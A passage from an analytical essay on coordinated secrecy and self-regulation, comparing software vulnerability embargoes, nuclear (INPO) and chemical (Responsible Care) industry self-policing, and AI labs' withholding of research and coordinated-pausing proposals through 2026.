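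Firms also deal with each other repeatedly. Early notice is valuable because it lets a firm protect its customers on the day the public learns of a flaw, and a firm that breaks an embargo may lose that notice in future. Let *v* be the value of early notice of one flaw, *g* the one-time gain from breaking an embargo, and *δ* what a benefit expected at the next flaw is worth today. If the others would exclude a breaker for good, a firm does better to keep the embargo when

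*vδ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*.

If breaking an embargo is worth three times as much to a firm as one early warning, *δ* must be at least 0.75 for the firm to keep the embargo. A large firm that receives such warnings every few weeks easily meets that condition, but a firm that expects to hear of only one flaw would lose no future warnings by breaking the embargo.

Leaving a firm off the next circulation list is a more believable penalty than many of those in cartel theory. Firms that start a price war hurt themselves, so they may prefer to forgive a cheat, but a discoverer gives up little by excluding a firm. Exclusion does leave the firm's customers unprotected when the flaw becomes public, which is a good reason to shorten the firm's notice, as Vanhoef did, before cutting it off completely.

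Exclusion from future briefings doesn't deter people who never received them. Matasano could lose future briefings, but Flake was only guessing from public information, and Gilmore wanted nothing that the NSA or Xerox could withhold. Szilard's plan to cut off Joliot had the same weakness, since the Paris group already had its own results. Software embargoes can still work despite such outsiders because the secret only has to last until enough users have installed the fix.

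### When discovery gets faster

AI tools that find flaws quickly weaken this protection, because each additional searcher may find the flaw during the embargo without having agreed to it. If these tools raised the monthly chance of disclosure from 5% to 20%, a three-month embargo would succeed only about half the time. To restore the original 86% chance of success, the firms would have to cut the embargo to about three weeks.

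That helps only if they can also repair the flaw in three weeks. The same tools can write and test patches, but hospitals, factories and government offices still have to install them, often on old equipment that they can't easily switch off. Replacing an encryption method takes longer still, as with the weaknesses whose details Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026. When repairs are slow, a shorter embargo leaves more users exposed when it ends, while a longer one gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Firms can reduce the damage by repairing the most important systems first, but each organisation they warn could also reveal the secret.

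## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: self-regulation with and without penalties

A software developer that breaks an embargo may hear about the next flaw a few weeks late. An American utility that left the nuclear industry's safety institute would face a heavier penalty, because it would probably lose the insurance on its reactors. Chemical companies also promised to regulate themselves, but little happened to those that ignored the promise. The nuclear and chemical companies wanted to prevent accidents and pollution rather than keep secrets, but like laboratories in a moratorium, each depended on the behaviour of others it could not control.

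### Hostages of each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees concluded that the utilities united against the threat from the industry's own unsafe members. Another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor, however well its owner ran it. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives the same motive.

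The utilities were also liable for each other's losses. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures them against damage to their own plants, is a mutual company owned by its customers. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*, it can bill members after a loss for ten times a base amount. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the federal law on nuclear liability had made the plants "the effective insurers of each other", and that the utilities realized this only after Three Mile Island.

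The industry's reputation was therefore close to a weakest-link good. A careful utility could not protect it alone, so it had a selfish reason to worry about the most careless utility.

### From inspection to insurance

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in 2011. About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people inspects each plant. Some are permanent INPO staff and others are on loan from other utilities. They study the plant's records for two weeks, spend two weeks on site and then write a report. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

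Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said this gets the industry's leaders "focused on the poor performer". They may also lend staff to help it improve.

NEIL adds a financial penalty. It sees the grades and charges lower premiums to plants that score well. It also requires a utility that leaves INPO to show how it will arrange equally good oversight. No utility has ever left. The commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the insurance of any that did.

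If a member ignores its findings, INPO first presses the chief executive, then the board of directors, and can then suspend the company. These steps closely resemble the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's villages. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, provides a backstop because it can order a plant to shut down. INPO keeps its reports confidential but tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

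### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The Philadelphia Electric Company resisted INPO for more than three years over its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter that the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 inspectors found that performance was declining, and INPO told the company's two top executives. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5, and Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive. The NRC criticised it too, and in November 1986 the agency's chairman met the chief executive privately. That autumn INPO improved the grade slightly, to 4.

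The company then hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw serious misconduct and reported it to management without success, so they went to the NRC. The agency confirmed reports that operators had slept on duty and at times left the control room area unattended (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). It ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987.

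At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. But the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel, and continued to blame the plant's staff rather than its own senior management. In August Pate told a committee of the company's board that management's basic approach had not changed. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another rating of 5.

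In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation until Pate insisted. The records contained reports that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights there. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the board committee that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". INPO also asked the company to send his letter to NEIL, the heads of the NRC and the plant's co-owners.

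Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, and other top executives later lost their jobs. In August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million. The NRC confirmed that this was its largest fine ever against a utility and that it had never before fined individual reactor operators. The company decided not to contest its fine (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). The shutdown had cost far more, a reported $58 million by late January.

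The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, and that a grade of 5 triggers one. The dates contradict both statements. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5, and the NRC acted on what it learned about the operators in March 1987. INPO's main achievement came after the shutdown, when it bypassed the executives and went to the board. By then the company could not restart the plant without the NRC's consent. Pate's chronology records no threat from NEIL, so the case is stronger evidence of the regulator's power than of the insurer's.

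The company never left INPO, so it was closer to a member that breaks the rules than to a company that refuses to join. INPO's inspections had found poor management long before the shutdown, but two years of private criticism achieved little.

### How much safer the plants became

Nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure and industrial accidents had each fallen by a factor of seven.

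It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC was regulating the utilities at the same time and every utility joined INPO, leaving researchers no similar plants outside it to compare. The system also missed problems, such as the damage to the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant whose owner had given too little attention to safety. INPO warned its members about the damage in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

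### A code without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and surveys showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes where the public thinks an industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe.

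The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but had not done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of plants' toxic chemical releases. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

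Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models, they improved significantly more slowly, measured by emissions relative to similar plants. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, though, because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In one firm-level model, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but by less than two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

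Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years' progress.

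Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. In an earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they explain that they did this using conditions at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana releases. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. If companies share such improvements between plants, the estimate could be wrong.

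### Why dirty firms join

King and Lenox also found that firms with higher emissions than similar companies were more likely to be members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection, the economic term for an arrangement attracting the least desirable participants. If nobody checks what members do, a company criticized for pollution can cite its membership as evidence of good intentions without reducing its emissions.

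Suppose membership costs 1 in fees. Its protection against critics is worth 6 to a dirty firm and 2 to a clean one, which has fewer critics. The dirty firm would have to spend 8 to follow the code, which the clean firm already does. Without penalties, the dirty firm joins, changes nothing and gains 5, while the clean firm gains 1.

If the association expelled firms that ignored the code, the dirty firm would lose 3 by joining and complying, so it would stay out. The membership would look better, but the dirty firm would pollute as much as before and could still damage the industry's reputation. It will join and clean up only if it would lose more than 3 by staying out. An effective scheme therefore has to penalize outsiders as well as members who cheat. NEIL does this for nuclear utilities, but a chemical company could stay outside Responsible Care and still do business.

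Selection can't fully explain the code's membership, because the association imposed the code on its existing members, many of whom had joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the programme after 1990. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

### The industry's reply

An industry representative answered this criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, a new security programme included outside verification, and a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. King's research had some influence on the reforms, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where King cites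 a federal report.

From 2005, the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, and gave them until the end of 2007 to complete the audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

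An auditor checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an earlier draft). A company could therefore pass and still pollute more than its competitors.

The best evidence for the industry concerns accidents before certification. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the estimates from both methods show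 a reduction. Critics who accept the pollution estimate can't easily dismiss this result, since the same two economists produced both with similar methods.

Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Cutting routine emissions mainly benefits other people. If so, an unenforced code can help companies do what already serves them, but does much less to make them sacrifice something for outsiders. A laboratory asked to give up priority is being asked to make that kind of sacrifice.

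### What nuclear operators had that chemical makers lacked

Both industries relied on peer pressure. Chemical executives also met regularly and urged lagging companies to improve. But INPO oversaw only 26 utilities in 2011, few enough for all their chief executives to meet in one room. Responsible Care had 130 to 160 members in the samples King and Lenox studied, and most chemical companies never joined.

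The chief executives at INPO's meeting also knew how each plant was doing, because experienced inspectors had examined it by common standards. Chemical plants make thousands of different products, so outsiders needed King and Lenox's statistical adjustments to compare their emissions. Nuclear utilities also faced larger shared losses. Bhopal damaged every chemical company's reputation, but chemical makers did not have to help pay for a competitor's ruined plant.

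NEIL and the NRC could each withhold something a nuclear operator needed, which gave INPO's criticism a force that the chemical association's lacked. An insurer is a useful gatekeeper because it loses money when a customer has an accident and so has its own reason to demand inspections. But its threat to withhold cover works only against companies that can't operate without it. Trade associations are in a weaker position, partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

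Competition may be the hardest difference for AI labs to overcome. When the utilities founded INPO, they were mostly local monopolies, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers to it. AI labs compete for the same customers, so a lab that helped a struggling rival might lose business to it, and inspectors on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a senior US official raised a similar objection to an INPO for oil companies, saying that they might refuse to reveal confidential technology to one another.

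Competition does not necessarily end a scheme that already works. INPO says utilities kept sharing safety information after the government opened parts of the electricity market to competition. But they had begun cooperating when they were monopolies, and they still needed insurance and the NRC's approval.

New companies also test self-regulation. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that a fair number of new nuclear companies have joined INPO's programme for suppliers, while others have not. INPO has set up a committee to hear what the new companies need and is considering how to adapt its methods for them. New firms ended many of the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied, but a company that wants to run a commercial reactor needs the NRC's permission.

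## What AI labs have published and withheld since 2019

Nobody needs a regulator's permission to publish a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text. When OpenAI decided in February 2019 that people might misuse its new model, GPT-2, it could withhold that model but could not stop other groups from publishing similar ones.

### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

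A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it writes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but at first released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, in November. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this "staged release" allowed time to study the risks and benefits between steps.

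Other groups could build GPT-2 themselves from OpenAI's paper. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had done so, and nobody had publicly released a full-size version. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, had decided against releasing the large model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back the larger versions of Grover, their similar model. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It was difficult because people had to talk candidly about unreleased systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation.

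Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a full-size copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to others. In *Addendum* he admits that his copy was much worse than the original. On one standard test, where lower is better, it scored 43.8 and OpenAI's model scored 18.7. He had used at least as much computing power as OpenAI, but not knowing every detail of its method held him back, much as not having Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement held back the Germans, though Leahy thought his mistakes would be easy to fix. He kept the model private despite its poor results, partly because somebody might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger one.

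Later that August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a full-size copy. They were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how the team adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from web pages recommended by Reddit users. Their model's scores were similar to the original's on most tests. They argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

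The students had made no promise, so they were not defectors. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details but could not reach them, whereas OpenAI had helped Leahy evaluate his model. Two cases are weak evidence, but Szilard's plan also suffered because the right people did not write to the physicists in Paris.

OpenAI kept to its schedule after the students published because it wanted to try out a complete staged release. When it released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Survey respondents gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. The students' decision therefore seems to have done little harm, but the delay may not have prevented much harm either. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later compared OpenAI's decision to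 delay to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

### How long cost keeps others out

Gokaslan and Cohen estimated that training their model took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Leahy had also used Google's chips. Google could have acted as a gatekeeper by refusing them the machines. The Brown group's post says only that Google's support did not imply endorsement of the group's views.

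The cost of matching GPT-2 has since fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train it in 2019. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent about $73 to train a model that outperformed it on a set of standard tests, using a single machine for three hours (quoted in Willison 2026). Some of the fall came from improvements that other programmers had published. If the cost of the largest training runs fell at the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $1 million in five years.

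Cost therefore delays poorer imitators but does little to stop a rich company or a government. It still limits how many groups can train a leading model from scratch, which helps an agreement because fewer parties must trust each other. The cost of training gives no protection once the weights are public. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after the company first let people use the model on its own computers.

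### From open papers to trade secrets

GPT-2 was a version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. As language models became valuable products, the leading labs published less about them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

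Commercial secrecy is more stable than a publication moratorium because a lab can profit from withholding its work whatever its rivals do. If one lab publishes a method, the others still gain by hiding their improvements to it. But commercial secrecy covers what is valuable to competitors, which may not be what is dangerous to the public. It also ends when a lab decides it can earn more by publishing.

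### Reasoning models: four months to a published method

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a long series of steps before answering. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. It also said that more training and more thinking time both improved the results. It did not publish the method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But rivals knew from the announcement that the approach worked and which general technique to try.

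The Chinese lab DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025. It began with a language model it already had and gave it problems, such as mathematics and programming tasks, whose answers a computer could check. The model received no human examples of reasoning. It answered each problem several times, and simple rules rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format. If answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, the training method gives it a score of

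*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*)/*s*,

where *m* is the average reward for that group of answers and *s* is their standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

The resulting model could reason, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, to address this, the lab started again with a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on a selection of its own best answers together with other material. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover the model, gives the total as about 800,000 samples. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded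 helpful and harmless answers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that DeepSeek's model was 130 days behind the first publicly available private model to reach the same score. DeepSeek released its model on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024.

If the American labs had thought this method dangerous and agreed to withhold it, but DeepSeek had not joined, the method would have stayed unpublished for about four months after OpenAI's announcement. In the earlier example of six labs, withholding a result was no longer worthwhile, even for labs that trusted each other completely, once the outsider had more than a 60% chance of finding and publishing it. If an outsider has an even chance of doing so within 130 days, and its daily chance is constant, its cumulative chance reaches 60% after 172 days. With the payoffs in that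 example, a six-month moratorium would be too long.

One case can't establish a typical delay. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before announcing o1, so it kept the method secret for longer than 130 days. A lab that also hid that its method worked would probably gain more time. But it could hardly sell the resulting model without revealing what the model could do, so it would give up revenue as well as credit.

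OpenAI did not publish its own method after DeepSeek's paper appeared, whereas Columbia published soon after Joliot refused. OpenAI could still profit from whatever its method did better than DeepSeek's. Keeping that method secret would not have helped a pact meant to keep reasoning models out of dangerous hands, because one good method is enough to build them. Such a pact could still have delayed the next improvement if its members were far enough ahead of DeepSeek to find it first.

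### How knowledge spreads without papers

An agreement between companies to withhold research does not stop employees from taking what they know to a new job. At least three of the six people credited with the GPT-2 paper later helped found other AI companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence) and David Luan (Adept). Even a researcher who takes no documents may remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months of work.

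Labs can also train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. They need access to the stronger model, but not to its weights or training method. A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's full reasoning, but it can't hide the answers it sells.

Releasing open weights spreads capability most directly, because others can run and modify the model. For each major open-weight release, Raschka identified the date when a proprietary model available to the public had first matched its score on a common index of benchmarks.

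| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag for these five ranges from about two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led the open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and was 93 days behind by then. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. The measured lag depends on the choice of tests. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) quotes a different index, on which only one rival scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag behind the best models could be longer.

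Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) argues that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help it compete with American labs. Szilard's plan for dated manuscripts would not persuade a company like this, because it wants users more than credit and would lose them by delaying.

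### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

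METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it could not fully describe some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed.

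A British parliamentary committee then asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, refused on 4 December to provide the redacted information. She called it highly commercially sensitive, repeated that it could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Outsiders cannot tell from these redactions how much of Anthropic's restraint was for the public's sake. The redactions also protect its lead and slow a race that it considers dangerous, so it would have had reason to make them even if it cared only about profit. That makes its silence fairly reliable, since the silence does not depend on any rival's promise, but it is not proof that Anthropic would withhold a result at its own expense.

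Readers also have to rely on METR's judgement, as editors in 1940 relied on Breit's subcommittee. The evidence allowed several interpretations, and METR and Anthropic did not always agree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without evidence that Anthropic keeps private.

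Redaction can also hide a method while confirming that it exists. Rivals now know that AI can speed up AI research considerably, just as they knew in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI showed clearer restraint with the weaknesses they announced on 5 December, because publishing the details would have brought both companies a great deal of credit. In a joint statement published by Anthropic, they say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They do not mention any promise to each other, or what either would do if the other published.

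Both companies will keep looking for weaknesses, so this is not a research pause. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The two companies could claim credit without explaining their methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that some attacks are very easy to check, because the attacker can recover secret keys and sign messages that somebody else has chosen. Such a demonstration would protect a lab's claim to have been first better than a dated, unpublished manuscript, but it would also tell every rival which algorithm to attack, and the companies have not named any.

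How soon will a third lab find the same weaknesses? The time between the first two discoveries gives a rough indication. Call it *g*, and suppose that discoveries arrive at a steady rate about which nothing else is known. (In statistical terms, the prior probability of each rate is proportional to one over the rate.) The chance that nobody else succeeds within a time *t* of the second discovery is then

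*g*/(*g* + *t*).

So there is an even chance of a third discovery within *g*, the gap between the first two. If the first two came two months apart, the secret would have a 22% chance of lasting another seven months. If they came six months apart, it would have a 46% chance. But a single gap is very little evidence, so the estimate is wide. With a gap of two months, the middle 80% of the range for the wait until a third discovery runs from about a week to a year and a half.

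Outsiders can't do this calculation properly, because the companies say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates. This is a sensible precaution, since the dates would help a rival judge how close it was, but it also makes it harder for everyone else to judge how quickly they need to act.

Anthropic and OpenAI have models of similar strength, so their near-simultaneous success may be weak evidence about labs that are further behind. Both also used unreleased models. If a third lab needs an equally strong one, the secret might last until such models become public and then for another two to six months, judging by the open-weight lag. But every other lab now knows from the announcement that there is something to find, and safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT don't restrain a model whose weights are public. A third lab may also have found the weaknesses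 already and kept quiet.

The companies need the secret to last only until organisations replace their old algorithms. The new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses, so publication cannot help anyone break into systems that have switched to them. As with an embargo on a software flaw, a leak does less damage as organisations repair more systems, and the discoverers can hope to publish within a few years. Physicists in 1939 had no such prospect, because nothing they did while they stayed silent would have made a bomb harmless.

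The timing is also fortunate, because organisations had begun moving to the new algorithms before these discoveries, in response to the threat from quantum computers. Green wrote in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (codebreaking), unless AI undermined all the hard problems on which cryptography depends (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Two things could further delay publication of the weaknesses. First, if they affect encryption as well as digital signatures, anyone who recorded messages before the switch to the replacements could use a published method to read them. Second, the replacements might fail too. One of the attacks that Anthropic published in July significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in use depended on HAWK, so publishing the attack was safe, and it warned engineers not to adopt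 the scheme as it stood. If a model found a similar weakness in one of the standards that organisations are now installing, the discoverers would have to keep it secret until cryptographers had agreed on another replacement.

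## AI labs' safety promises and the 2026 attempt to slow down together

When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic findings, neither announced what it would do if the other published. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), had proposed a way for labs to settle such questions in advance. Under their scheme, a dangerous test result at any one lab triggers both a research pause and a publication moratorium.

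### Five steps and four versions

The labs test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research. The other labs then learn of the failure and do the same. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. The labs resume only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

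Participating labs would stop publishing because other groups could use the research to build similar models quickly. Alaga and Schuett were less certain that labs should stop the related research itself. If that research continued, labs would keep learning things they could not publish, as under Szilard's plan. Participants would also have to keep the weights of their leading models private, because a lab can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

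The warning to other labs could itself do harm, because they would learn from it that the dangerous ability is within reach. OpenAI's rivals learned something similar when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. A warning sent through a shared auditor would at least reach only participants, while a public announcement would also reach holdouts.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

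| Version | Who informs the other labs | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Labs publish their test results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each lab for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The lab whose model failed | The other labs, with contractual penalties | The labs together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
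| Required pausing | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They like the voluntary version least, partly because a single lab that does not take part "might be enough to cause severe harm". A contract is stronger, but a lab could still break it and pay the penalty. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it would test every lab's models the same way, though they expect labs to accept one only if their main competitors do too. If labs could choose different auditors, a lab that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. Only the legal version binds a lab that refuses to take part, and only where the law applies.

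Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. But Alaga and Schuett did not define how dangerous an ability must be to justify a pause, or which models count as similar. Labs would have to agree on both before a pause could work.

### What labs promised to do about a rival

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The promise had no exception for cases where a rival ignored it. But each company set its own limits and faced no penalty for exceeding them, so a company could keep its promise by setting them high.

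OpenAI added an exception to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective.

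This exception makes sense for dangers that resemble a leaked secret. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, another company's refusal to provide them prevents little harm. The exception makes less sense for dangers that each lab creates separately, such as losing control of its own model. OpenAI's safeguards against those dangers remain as useful after a rival drops its own, just as other clinics' restraint still protected children after He Jiankui's experiment.

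Anthropic also made its promises more conditional. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it revised the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made its promise to delay development depend on whether it was ahead of its competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading labs verifiably did the same.

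Critics can reasonably call these changes a retreat, but conditional commitments held the coalition together in the earlier example of six labs. Such commitments work only if everyone can tell who has complied. No system for checking this existed in June 2026, so Anthropic's promise did not yet require it to do anything.

The European Union handled a holdout differently. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models could sign to show they were complying with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

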